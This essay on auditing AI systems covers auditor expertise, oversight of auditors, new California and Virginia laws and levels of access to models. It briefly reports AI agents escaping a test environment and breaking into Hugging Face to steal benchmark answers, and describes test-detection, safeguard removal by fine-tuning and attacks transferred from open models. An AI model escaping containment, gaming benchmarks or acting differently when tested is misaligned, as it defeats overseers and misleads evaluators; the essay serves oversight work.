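Suppose a developer promises never to release a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and says its safety committee approved the latest model after seeing the test results. Checking this takes at least five skills.

| Skill | What the auditor has to find out | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring model behavior | Did the tests bring out the most that the model can do? | Machine learning researchers |
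| Security testing | Could someone get around the safeguards or steal the weights? | Penetration testers, who break into systems at the owner's request |
| Statistics | Could the result be due to chance? | Statisticians |
| Knowledge of the field of use | Would the model's answers really help an amateur in a laboratory? | Biologists |
| Examining governance and records | Did the committee see the results before it approved the model? | Accountants and lawyers |

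An accountant would know how to trace the approval of a model's release to the committee's minutes, and might notice that somebody had written them a week after the release. But few accountants could tell that the testers had made the model look harmless by asking their questions badly. A machine learning researcher would be more likely to spot the bad test, but might accept a spreadsheet of results without asking who had prepared it and what they had left out. Neither could say whether the instructions the model gave would work in a laboratory.

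Audits of hiring software need a similar mix of expertise. If a tool selects 10 of 20 men and 8 of 20 women, the impact ratio is 0.8. Selecting one more woman would raise it to 0.9, so a statistician would warn that numbers this small prove very little. An expert on the job is needed to judge whether the tool asks about anything relevant to that job.

In *AI Auditing*, Farley and Lansang (2025) imagine an insurer whose software charges more in certain parts of town. A statistician could find the higher premiums by sending in test applications. The cause is old data from when those areas had many young drivers and more accidents. Someone who knows car insurance would think of that much sooner than the statistician.

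One missing skill can waste the others. Suppose that a problem comes to light only if the team does all five jobs well, and that it has a 90% chance of doing each one well. The chance of finding the problem is then

$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59.$$

If the team has no biologist and only a 30% chance of doing the biology correctly, its overall chance of success falls to $0.9^4 \times 0.3 \approx 0.20$. The example exaggerates the effect of a missing skill, since few real problems require all five skills at once. But a team of four excellent machine learning researchers would usually gain more from hiring a biologist than from hiring a fifth machine learning researcher.

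### Putting a team together

In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko interviewed Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks an audit team should include every role found on the development team, because it can't audit the work of a role it lacks.

Chiodo's rule is more useful for finding gaps in an audit team's knowledge than as a literal requirement. The team can ask which parts of the developer's work none of its members would understand. Taken literally, the rule would require the auditor of a frontier developer to be almost a frontier developer itself. Checking work is often easier than doing it, and financial auditors don't need all of their clients' expertise. They can count bicycles without knowing how to build one, and they can consult a geologist if a client's accounts depend on the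 size of an oil field.

Brundage and colleagues expect most auditors to fill these gaps by subcontracting or forming a consortium. A large accounting firm might examine the records while a small research organization tests the model. One lead auditor would take responsibility for the scope, the conclusions and the report.

When several specialists divide an audit, some of the work can go undone. A penetration tester may check whether a thief could copy the company's files, and a model evaluator may check the model's answers, while each assumes that the other has checked whether someone could tamper with the training data. Brundage and colleagues therefore want the lead auditor to see the security testers' findings even if the developer hired those testers separately. They also admit that a lead auditor could be a front for a subcontractor who does all the work. They suggest that lead auditors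 sign their findings, and cite research from financial auditing in which a signature requirement improved results. A signature gives lead auditors a reason to be careful, but they also need to know enough about a subcontractor's field, such as biology, to ask the right questions.

Auditing frontier developers may take fairly few people. If each audit took 15 people four months, it would use five person-years, and the six companies in the White House accord would need about 30 full-time auditors. Stein and colleagues estimated hundreds of employees, but for a public body with a much wider job. Finding the right 30 people is harder, because developers want to hire them too and can offer them shares.

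Many of the experts who could audit developers already own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues worry that excluding all of these experts would leave too few auditors. They would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, but let other team members take part if they disclose theirs. Where a long cooling-off period isn't practical, a developer's recent employee could work as a subcontractor on one narrow technical task. This seems a reasonable compromise while experts are scarce, though the person who best understands a developer's weaknesses may also lose the most money if the report reveals them.

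Many employers need an audit of their hiring software, and the arithmetic is simple enough that many people can do it, including people with few other relevant skills.

### How other fields vouch for their experts

Most readers of an audit report can't judge the auditor any better than they can judge the company. Akerlof described the same problem in the used-car market, where buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones. Older professions use several methods at once to deal with this problem among their auditors.

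American accountants must earn a degree, work under supervision and pass a four-part exam to get a license. An exam shows what someone knew on the day they took it, if they took it honestly. In 2022 the accounting firm EY paid \$100 million after admitting that many of its auditors had cheated on tests required to get or keep their licenses, including tests on ethics.

Accreditation usually applies to a whole firm or laboratory. An accreditation body periodically sends assessors to look at the equipment, read the procedures and watch people work. American medical laboratories must also pass proficiency tests for many of the analyses they do. Several times a year they receive samples whose contents the sender knows, and a laboratory that gets too many wrong can lose the right to do that analysis.

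An accreditation body for AI auditors could copy this by giving auditors a model with a planted flaw. That would test their ability more directly than reading a description of their methods. The test would be somewhat easier than a real audit, since the auditors would know there was something to find.

Examiners and courts can compare an auditor's work with published standards. A licensing board can suspend or expel an accountant who ignores them, and investors who lose money may be able to sue. Lawsuits work best when victims know they have suffered a loss and can connect it to the audit, but a rejected job applicant may not know there was an audit.

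Discipline and lawsuits also tend to come after something has gone wrong. To find careless work earlier, somebody has to examine audits that nobody has complained about.

### How an inspection of an auditor works

Until 2002, the big American accounting firms reviewed each other, which gave them little reason to be harsh. Deloitte reviewed Arthur Andersen in 2001 and gave it a clean report around the time Enron collapsed.

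The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 gave the job of overseeing public companies' auditors to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation. The SEC appoints its members and approves its standards and budget. Most of its money comes from mandatory fees on listed companies and brokers, so the audit firms it inspects can't cut its funding. Every firm that audits a company listed in the United States must register with the board. The board inspects firms with more than 100 such clients every year, and smaller ones at least once every three years.

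If the board inspects the firm that audited the bicycle maker, the inspectors choose which of the firm's audits to examine, most by risk and some at random. They then pick the parts of each audit where mistakes are most likely, such as the December sales. They read the auditor's working papers and question the people who did the audit, but they don't count the bicycles themselves. If the papers don't support the auditor's conclusion, the inspectors say so in writing, and the firm can reply.

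The board publishes a report on the firm without naming its clients. Criticism of the firm's general quality controls stays secret if the firm fixes the problem within a year. This gives firms a strong reason to fix problems quickly, but it also keeps some of the most useful information from anyone choosing an auditor.

Inspectors found serious deficiencies in 40% of the financial audits they examined in 2022, 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. At the four largest firms, the rate fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024. A serious deficiency means the auditor gave an opinion without enough evidence, though the client's accounts may still have been correct. The rate for all audits is probably lower, since inspectors look for risky ones. These rates are still high for a profession that has had examinations and detailed standards for generations, especially since the auditors knew they might be inspected.

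### Whether inspections improve audits

Some countries used to refuse entry to the board's inspectors, so researchers could compare auditors the board could inspect with auditors it could not. The accounting scholar Phillip Lamoreaux did this in a 2016 study of the auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. Auditors whom the board could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business, and they reported more weaknesses in clients' internal controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. Countries that kept inspectors out may differ in other ways too, so inspections may not explain the whole difference.

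China kept the board's inspectors out until 2022. When they got in, they examined eight audits by KPMG's firm in mainland China and PwC's in Hong Kong, and found serious deficiencies in seven. Eight audits are too few for a reliable rate, but this was a poor result for two of the best-known names in accounting.

Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020) compared companies whose auditors came under a new inspection system at different times. A company's share price reacted more strongly to surprising earnings once its auditor was subject to inspection. Investors apparently trusted the reported earnings more, though this doesn't prove that the figures had become more accurate.

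Inspections also changed who was in the market. DeFond and Lennox reported in 2011 that more than 600 small auditors stopped auditing listed companies after the 2002 law. Those that left tended to be worse than those that stayed, and the auditors who replaced them were more willing to give warnings.

None of this evidence is as strong as the randomized trial in Gujarat. But the studies used different methods and all found some improvement, so inspections probably make auditors more careful. The back-checkers in Gujarat measured the pollution again, while the accounting board mostly checks whether an auditor's papers support the conclusion. An auditor who invents a convincing set of papers might therefore pass the board's inspection.

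### Certificates for AI auditors

AI already has one international system for checking auditors. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard, covers an organization's AI management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities and procedures for developing or using AI. Certification bodies audit companies against this standard. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for those certification bodies, including what their auditors must know about AI. National accreditation bodies can use it to decide which certification bodies to recognize.

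In January 2025, Anthropic announced that Schellman had certified it under ISO/IEC 42001. Schellman is run by Desai, who later asked who audits the AI auditors. The firm was already accredited, but that could only have been under the general rules for certification bodies and whatever its accreditor had added, because ISO/IEC 42006 came out six months later.

Unlike most other proposals for AI auditors, the system already has working institutions. But a management system certificate mainly concerns the last skill in the table, examining governance and records. A company with clear responsibilities and orderly procedures can still release a dangerous model, because the certificate doesn't limit what the model may do.

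The American accountants' institute, AICPA, also has a joint scheme with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that offers insurance for AI agents and publishes a standard for them called AIUC-1. The combination makes sense, since accountants have long-established rules on evidence and professional conduct but little experience of testing AI agents. An insurer also has good reason to want accurate audits, because it pays for the accidents. But AIUC wants companies to adopt its standard and buy insurance, and a very strict audit could put them off.

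### California's two laws

On September 9, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on AI auditors. One creates an optional mark of approval, and the other a compulsory register with no test of ability. Transparency Coalition lobbied for the bills, and in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* it generously describes them as creating a state licensing process.

The optional mark comes from SB 813, whose final text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). By January 1, 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating auditors as "independent verification organizations". It must consider whether an applicant can assess an AI system's risks, has enough technical staff, manages conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. Applicants must submit their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they plan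 to use.

The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. It has to consider misleading statements in audit reports, missing documentation, cybersecurity lapses and conduct that casts doubt on an organization's competence. Each designated organization must send the agency and the Legislature a yearly report on its standards, methods and relevant changes in funding.

The law doesn't require any company to have an audit, but it offers a small incentive. If someone sues a developer over harm from its AI, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence, although it doesn't settle the case. An earlier version, described in a California Assembly analysis, would have set up a state commission on AI standards and safety. The final law instead relies on the agency and on working groups, which must include safety experts and engineers from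 competing AI companies.

AB 1405 creates the register. Under the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" from January 1, 2029, without registering. A covered audit assesses internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. According to a California Senate analysis, a 2025 version applied only to audits that a state law required. The final wording is broader and seems to include audits that developers buy voluntarily to check their compliance. The change matters because California's frontier law doesn't require audits.

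To register, an auditor pays a fee and submits its contact details, any accreditations it holds, a description of up to 500 words, and its operating procedure, with trade secrets removed. It must also state which standards it uses and its basis for claiming that its methods are accurate. Auditors take no examination, and the law doesn't tell the agency to check whether their methods work. The state must post a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

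The people a registered auditor assigns to an audit must "collectively possess" the necessary skills, which suits mixed teams and consortia. Auditors can't audit their own work. They must explain in their report what they didn't assess and where there were gaps in the evidence or access, and they must keep the supporting documents for 10 years. The final law bans them from seeking or accepting a job with the auditee while they are working on the audit, but it drops an earlier version's ban on taking one for 12 months afterward.

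The weakest part of the law is how the state finds out that an auditor has broken it. The agency may investigate when it receives a report of misconduct, and it can remove the auditor from the register after giving it a chance to fix the problem. But a developer that gets a lenient audit has no reason to complain, and the people a bad audit puts at risk will rarely have seen the auditor's work. The most likely source of a useful complaint is an employee of the auditor, and the law sensibly protects employees who come forward. The accounting board, by contrast, can act without waiting for a complaint.

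The law treats licensed accountants separately, counting them as meeting its independence and competence requirements if they follow their own profession's rules. Those rules also require competence, so accountants are not entirely exempt. But complaints about them go to the California Board of Accountancy, which may have to decide whether a team properly tested a model's biological knowledge and would need outside help to do so.

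### Virginia's study

A February draft of the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 797* (2026) would have required organizations that verify AI systems to get a state license. The legislature replaced that requirement with a study. The governor approved the bill on April 8, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026).

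The final text, in Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), requires a legislative commission on technology to evaluate whether a framework for independent verification organizations is feasible. The commission must consider the risks of AI systems used in the state, whether anyone can measure those risks, what other states do and how much a framework would cost. It must examine licensing only if it recommends a framework. Its report was due on November 1, 2026, and the legislature gave it \$25,000, according to Virginia General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). That would pay for a review of existing research, but not for much testing of whether auditors can do the job.

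Of the three states with new laws, Illinois will require audits from January 2028 but will not check auditors' qualifications. California will start registering auditors a year later, without requiring audits, and Virginia has asked for advice.

### An auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create a non-profit body modeled on the accounting board. It would write standards, certify auditors, review the quality of their audits and revoke the accreditation of bad auditors. The government would have the final say on the standards, which would give them authority, but the body could move faster than a government agency. Accreditation would have several tiers, with endorsements for specialties, so one person might qualify to lead a whole audit and another only to test for biological risks. In the meantime, developers, philanthropists, investors and insurers could pay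 for independent studies of how good existing audits are.

In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue that fixed standards for AI soon go out of date and that having many inconsistent ones is harmful. They also argue that industry-written standards lack credibility and that regulation tends to become a static barrier. They propose a permanent board that would keep revising audit standards, with continuing input from the people AI affects.

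Constantly revising the standard makes it hard for readers to compare this year's audit with last year's, but an outdated test can mislead them too. A board could limit the confusion by keeping the rules on evidence and independence fairly stable and updating the technical tests more often.

An oversight body for frontier audits would also work on a much smaller scale than the accounting board. With only six audits a year, it could examine every one, but a deficiency rate would be of little use to readers, since a single bad audit would change it by 17 percentage points. Its inspectors would come from the same small group of experts as the auditors. Accounting has far more people, but close ties between inspectors and auditors have still caused trouble there. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, with help from board employees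 who had moved to KPMG or hoped to. KPMG's staff then improved some of the audit papers before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 the firm paid \$50 million to settle this case and another over cheating on training tests.

Such a body is also vulnerable to politics. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the accounting board and moved its work to the SEC. The Senate removed that provision.

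### Whether to license auditors now

Business groups opposed California's bills partly because they considered them premature. Citizen Portal reports that the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature", arguing that nobody has objective standards for judging the quality of AI auditors, and predicted that a register without such standards would "breed distrust". Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, objected to California creating its own system while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both bills.

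These groups have an interest in less regulation, but they are right about the standards. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Wright, 2022) summarizes a survey of people who audit algorithms, in which only 7% used a standardized method and only 1% thought the existing rules were sufficient. The survey is four years old, but there is still no generally accepted method for an exam to test. A licensing test written today might reward people for knowing procedures that don't find the most important problems. Once many auditors had built their businesses on those procedures, they would have a reason to resist better ones.

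Official approval can also protect a few firms from competition. In 1975 the SEC began to treat the ratings of certain "nationally recognized" credit rating agencies as official for some purposes. It never published clear criteria for recognition, and by the early 2000s, after several mergers, only three recognized agencies were left. Those three later gave top ratings to many of the mortgage securities that failed in the financial crisis. California's designation could have a similar effect if customers and courts come to expect it and only a few organizations have it, although the law requires public criteria.

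Fees could make this worse. AB 1405 lets the agency charge auditors up to the reasonable cost of running the register. Suppose, for illustration, that the register cost \$5 million a year and 100 auditors split that equally. Each would pay \$50,000. A large accounting firm could easily pay that, but a firm with two employees might have to close. Scaling the fee to the auditor's revenue would avoid much of the problem.

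Delaying licensing also has risks. New York's hiring law requires auditors to be independent but not to pass an examination or hold accreditation. If anyone can call themselves an auditor, companies that want an easy report will find someone to write it, and competent auditors will have to compete on price with whoever does. The financial auditors who left the market after 2002 were mostly the weaker ones, which suggests that losing some auditors isn't always bad. But the accounting board had established standards for telling weak work from good work, and an AI licensing board wouldn't have them yet.

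It is probably best to register auditors and inspect their work now, and to require a general license later. Inspectors can notice that an auditor never ran the tests it reported, or that nobody on the team understood biology, without having a perfect standard. Licenses for particular skills could come sooner where good tests of ability exist, as they do for some kinds of security work. Over time, inspections and tests with planted flaws would show which methods find problems, and a licensing exam could then cover those methods.

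California already has part of this. Its agency may adopt further standards on auditors' competence, and from 2029 it will know who the auditors are. Auditors will also keep 10 years of working papers, but the law doesn't assign anyone to read them unless somebody complains.

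## What the auditor is allowed to see

Even a skilled auditor can judge only the evidence they are able to see. Suppose a bank uses a machine learning model to decide who gets a loan, and local people suspect that the model uses postcodes as a stand-in for race. The model is not given anyone's race. But the bank lends in two districts, Northfield, where most residents are white, and Southgate, where most are Black, so an applicant's postcode is a good clue to their race.

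In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) sort access by how much of the system an auditor can see. Black-box access covers only inputs and outputs, grey-box access adds some internal information, and white-box access covers the whole model. They call access to material around the model, such as training data, documents and the company's own test results, "outside-the-box" access.

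### Outputs only

With black-box access, the auditor sends the bank's model 1,000 pairs of made-up applications. The applications in each pair are identical except that one has a Northfield address and the other a Southgate address. The model approves 700 of the Northfield applications and 610 of the Southgate ones. The difference in address must have caused the gap.

Cen and Alur consider black-box access the minimum for a meaningful audit, because it produces evidence about the specific model the bank uses. The auditor doesn't need to know how the model works, and can send the same applications to another bank's model or to this bank's next one. The auditor can also test kinds of applicants the bank has never had.

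The pairs don't show why the postcode matters. Perhaps Southgate floods more often, and the model has learned that flooded homeowners miss payments. The auditor could try postcodes from mostly white districts that flood just as often. If the model penalizes those postcodes less, the suspicion about race gets stronger. But the auditor has to think of each possible explanation and test it separately. If the application form has 20 questions with 10 possible answers each, there are $10^{20}$ possible applications, too many for anyone to try. Casper and colleagues add that a company that knows the test cases can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

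### Probabilities and reasoning

The bank's model calculates the probability that an applicant will repay, and the bank lends if it is at least 80%. One applicant gets 91% with a Northfield address and 84% with a Southgate address. The bank approves both applications, so an auditor needs to see the probabilities, not just the decisions, to find the seven-percentage-point penalty from this single pair. If the penalty is the same for everyone, any Southgate applicant who would have scored between 80% and 87% in Northfield is denied a loan because of it.

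Probabilities are also useful for testing language models, which choose each word partly at random. Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts. An auditor who sees only the text needs about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing that answer, since $0.999^{3000} \approx 0.05$. If the auditor knows the answer's wording and can see the model's probabilities, they can calculate the chance of that answer directly.

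Many language models also write out their reasoning before they answer, though developers often hide the raw text from users. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note that this text can help evaluators distinguish a model that can't do a task from one that refuses to. If the bank used a language model, the reasoning might mention a "declining neighborhood", which would be a useful lead. But leaving out the neighborhood wouldn't clear the bank. Casper and colleagues cite research showing that language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match how the models reached those decisions.

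### Inside the model

If the bank's model is a simple formula, an auditor with white-box access can read the weight for each postcode. In a large neural network, the auditor has to look for patterns in the activations, the numbers the network computes while producing its answer.

Casper and colleagues describe a way to do this for a chatbot that may flatter its users' politics, and the method also works for the bank. The auditor trains a small model to predict applicants' race from the activations of the bank's model. If it can't do better than chance, that is fairly strong evidence that the bank's model isn't using race, even indirectly. If it can, the result is less clear, because any model that takes in a postcode has some information about race, whether or not it uses it. The auditor could then alter the pattern that tracks race and see whether the scores change. But a change wouldn't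 prove that the model uses race, because the same pattern might also track something like house prices.

White-box access also makes it much faster to search for failures, because the auditor can compute gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each input changed slightly. A small color picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of about 150,000 numbers. An auditor with black-box access would have to change them one at a time, which would take about 150,000 queries, whereas one with white-box access can measure the effect of every number in a single calculation. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from researchers who designed them on open models and then tried them on the closed ones.

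An auditor who can also fine-tune a model can look for abilities that its safety training has hidden but not removed. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which further training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safeguards. These results show frontier developers what a thief could do with stolen weights.

### Training data

The bank trained its model on old loan applications. Looking through them, the auditor finds that the model learned to predict whether a loan officer had approved the application, not whether the customer repaid. The officers had often turned down people from Southgate who had the same incomes and debts as people they approved from Northfield. That is a plausible explanation for the penalty, and the auditor would have struggled to find it from the outputs.

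But the auditor couldn't have established the penalty from the old applications alone. Cen and Alur point out that developers can train very different models on the same data, depending on their other choices. One might copy the loan officers' prejudice closely, and another might depend mostly on income.

The applications might not record race either. American law generally bars lenders from asking about it except for mortgages, so auditors often estimate it from surnames and addresses. Here the estimate would depend partly on the postcode, so it would be a poor way to test whether the postcode stands in for race. Asking a sample of customers their race might work better.

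An auditor who sees the details of a training procedure can spot a bad decision before it does much harm. Cen and Alur give the example of Facebook, which around 2017 gave emoji reactions five times the weight of "likes" in ranking what users saw. The company's own researchers later found that posts that drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor who saw the formula could have asked Facebook to justify the weighting, even without being able to predict exactly what would happen.

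### Records and staff

The auditor finds a memo in the bank's files from an analyst who had tested a version of the model without postcodes. That version was almost as accurate and approved more people from Southgate. A manager read the memo and kept the postcodes. The auditor could not have learned this from the model alone, and it matters because, as Cen and Alur note, much of American law takes intent into account.

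Auditors can also use records to find where a company has misread its own evidence. METR (2026) reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic published in February and found that the company's summary of a staff survey counted a missing response as a "no". METR read a private version of a later report for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

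Records are limited as evidence because the company writes them and usually chooses which ones to hand over. When METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, Anthropic gave it existing internal documents, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees. Interviews are useful partly because the auditor can ask follow-up questions and compare different people's answers. But an honest employee may still be wrong about what the model does. The manager at the bank, for example, might sincerely believe that the postcodes only reflect flooding.

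### How much is enough

Casper and colleagues call black-box access insufficient, while Cen and Alur call it the minimum. Their positions are closer than the titles and slogans suggest, because Cen and Alur agree that auditors often need more. But they think auditors rarely need everything, because a procedure for auditing many companies can't be tailored to the details of each system.

To check whether the bank approves fewer people from Southgate, the auditor needs only the outputs and a realistic set of applications. Outputs are much weaker evidence of whether a frontier model could help someone make a biological weapon, because 10,000 harmless answers don't rule out a harmful one. White-box access would help, though in 2024 Casper and colleagues still called the methods for interpreting a model's internals imperfect.

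The law can also affect how much a company is willing to show. A bank has a reason to hand over as little as possible if the auditor must presume it innocent, but a reason to open its files if it must prove that it doesn't discriminate. Cen and Alur complain that New York's hiring law calls for "statistically significant" data without specifying which presumption applies.

### Visits, surprise and secrecy

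Auditors in other fields often inspect facilities in person. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors, from about 80 countries, who visit nuclear sites. Casper and colleagues see this as a precedent for letting auditors examine a model on the developer's premises.

A visit is more informative if the company doesn't know when it will happen. American nursing homes must accept unannounced inspections, because a home that knew the date could bring in extra staff for the day. The FDA has usually inspected American drug factories without warning but often gave foreign ones up to 12 weeks' notice, long enough to repaint a factory or rewrite its records. Similarly, an auditor of algorithms could ask for the logs from a randomly chosen day, or test the product from an account the company doesn't know is the auditor's.

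Auditors promise to keep what they learn secret in return for this access. Accounting firms train their staff in confidentiality and sign contracts that make them liable for leaks. Before a merger, companies often show their most sensitive records only to a "clean team", whose members take no part in decisions where the information would give them an unfair advantage.

Some AI evaluators have adopted similar habits. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy, background checks, and training in which new employees practice deflecting awkward questions. Staff refer to an unreleased model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". They avoid even confirming that they *don't* have access to a model, since people could then work out by elimination which models they do have access to.

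METR also asks its staff to avoid sweeping comments about AI companies and to base any comments on public information. Under these rules, the people who know most about a developer may be among the least free to talk about it, so the published report is more important to the public.

### Testing the right system

In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that could recognize an emissions test. It used clues such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers in a laboratory. During a test, the software turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by driving the cars with portable equipment on board.

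Tests of an AI system don't always show how it behaves in practice. Volkswagen's software reduced emissions when it detected a test, and a bank could give the auditor a copy of its model with the postcodes removed. Cen and Alur are therefore too optimistic when they argue that employees can behave differently in front of an auditor but tests of an AI system are guaranteed to reflect its real behaviour, though they do list manipulation among the problems for future research. Tests can also mislead when nobody is trying to cheat. Brundage and colleagues report that some AI providers switch to weaker or compressed models when their servers are overloaded, without telling evaluators.

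One remedy is to compare fingerprints, which are short codes that a standard formula computes from the file containing the weights. Changing even one weight produces a different code, so if the code for the test copy matches the code for the model on the bank's servers, the files are the same. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, and from the second level up, auditors would confirm that the tested system is the deployed one.

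But a fingerprint wouldn't have caught Volkswagen, because the car in the laboratory was identical to the cars on the road. The auditor also has to compare behavior. At the bank, the auditor could pick 500 of last month's real applications at random and run them through the test copy. If the results differ from the bank's decisions in 40 cases, either the bank is using a different model or something besides the model, such as a manager overruling it, affects who gets a loan.

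### What frontier developers allow

Brundage and colleagues surveyed how outsiders were assessing frontier models at the end of 2025. Most evaluators had the same access as the public. A few tested models before release, but rarely more than a few weeks before. Evaluators almost never saw training data, model internals or even basic documents about how the developer had trained the model. In the best cases Brundage and colleagues knew of, access included some reasoning text, a version of the model without its usual refusals, limited documents and a single staff interview.

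Evaluators also faced strict limits on queries, software bugs that appeared only after hours of testing, and tight deadlines. Charnock and colleagues mention, for example, that Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Developers often wouldn't promise not to train on the evaluators' questions, which could make the next round of tests useless.

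Access improved during 2026, at least for METR. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and see the models' raw reasoning, and they answered questions about how they used and monitored AI. The companies had no right to approve the final report, but they could remove their own confidential information, and any of them could have dropped out without METR telling anyone. METR admits that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that its need for good relationships with the companies affected its judgment.

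In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to a benchmark. OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research investigate. They worked on its premises for six days, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). OpenAI also limited the period they could examine to July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

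METR had asked for much more access in general. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, this included running every model involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behavior. METR thought a full investigation could take weeks or months. Six days may be enough to reconstruct what the agents did, but finding out which part of their training led them to do it would be much harder.

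METR's assessment of Anthropic's research that autumn took 11 weeks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR interviewed about 15 employees and saw figures on computing, staffing and the performance of unreleased models. But METR didn't have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems. METR writes that much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, so readers can't check whether METR chose the right one.

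Fifteen interviews are a big improvement on one. But these cases involve a single evaluator with unusually good relationships, and the company could have refused each time. In finance, a company can also refuse to show its auditor a record, but the auditor can then decline to give an opinion, which alarms investors. Brundage and colleagues want auditors of AI companies to assume the worst when a company withholds something without a good reason.

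The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define the word. It mentions three standards that could count as appropriate, and Charnock and colleagues suggest what each could mean.

| Standard in the code | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Best practice" | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a model with little risk |
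| "State of the art" | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in capabilities |
| "More innovative" | White-box | Comprehensive | A major leap in capabilities, or a release that depends on the results |

On this reading, a developer could meet "best practice" by giving auditors only the weakest kind of access. That describes developers' current behavior fairly well, but it would be a low standard for a law.

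### Auditing without permission

Outside investigators don't have to negotiate over access, but they may face legal pressure from the company they are investigating. In 2020, researchers at New York University asked volunteers to install a browser extension that copied the political advertisements Facebook showed them. Facebook told the researchers to stop, and in August 2021 it disabled their accounts, which also cut them off from its official library of advertisements. Facebook said it was protecting users' privacy, as a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required. An FTC official replied that the settlement did not prevent exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

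AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit in Berlin, collected data from about 1,500 volunteers who used Instagram, which Facebook owned. It found signs that Instagram favored pictures of people showing bare skin. AlgorithmWatch ended the project in July 2021 after Facebook accused it of breaking Instagram's terms of service. AlgorithmWatch said it couldn't risk a lawsuit against such a rich company, but Facebook denied having threatened one.

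Facebook's privacy argument had some force. Volunteers can agree to share what appears on their own screens, but that may include posts from friends who haven't agreed. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reviewed the New York extension and found that it did not collect friends' posts. Careful design can therefore solve much of the problem, but someone other than Facebook has to be able to judge it.

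In the United States, researchers also worried that breaking a website's terms might be a crime under an anti-hacking law. Sandvig, who had proposed audits of algorithms in 2014, and several others sued the government over the law. In 2020 a federal court concluded that breaking the terms alone was not a crime under that law. A company can still sue for breach of contract or close the researcher's account.

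Researchers who test AI models face a similar problem, because a developer's terms usually forbid attempts to get around its safeguards. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers offer a legal safe harbor, a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and disclose problems responsibly. They also proposed a technical safe harbor, a promise not to suspend those researchers' accounts. Brundage and colleagues also recommend safe harbors for auditors who follow established best practices.

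The main difficulty is telling researchers and criminals apart, since either might ask a model a hundred times how to make nerve gas. Universities or other trusted bodies could vouch for researchers in advance, but the company would then know which accounts were theirs and could treat them differently, much as Volkswagen's cars behaved differently during laboratory tests. One answer would be to let researchers test anonymously and prove who they are only if the company suspends their accounts.

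The EU has gone further by giving researchers a right to data. Under its Digital Services Act, they can apply to a national regulator for confidential data from online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must be studying the risks these services pose to society, belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data safe. The platform can object that a request would endanger its security or trade secrets, but must then suggest another way to provide the information.

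The detailed rules for confidential data took effect only in October 2025, three years after the law passed. The law also gives researchers a right to public data, and in December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing that access. Researchers no longer depend on a platform's goodwill, though they may need a regulator willing to pursue a long case if a platform refuses. The law covers only platforms and search engines, so it wouldn't help anyone investigate the bank.

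### What companies stand to lose

Companies have good reasons to be careful about whom they let in. Cen and Alur say the training procedure is arguably the most valuable intellectual property behind a commercial model. One worry is that auditors will pass such secrets to a competitor. Casper and colleagues reply that developers may already take a bigger risk with their own employees, whom competitors regularly try to hire.

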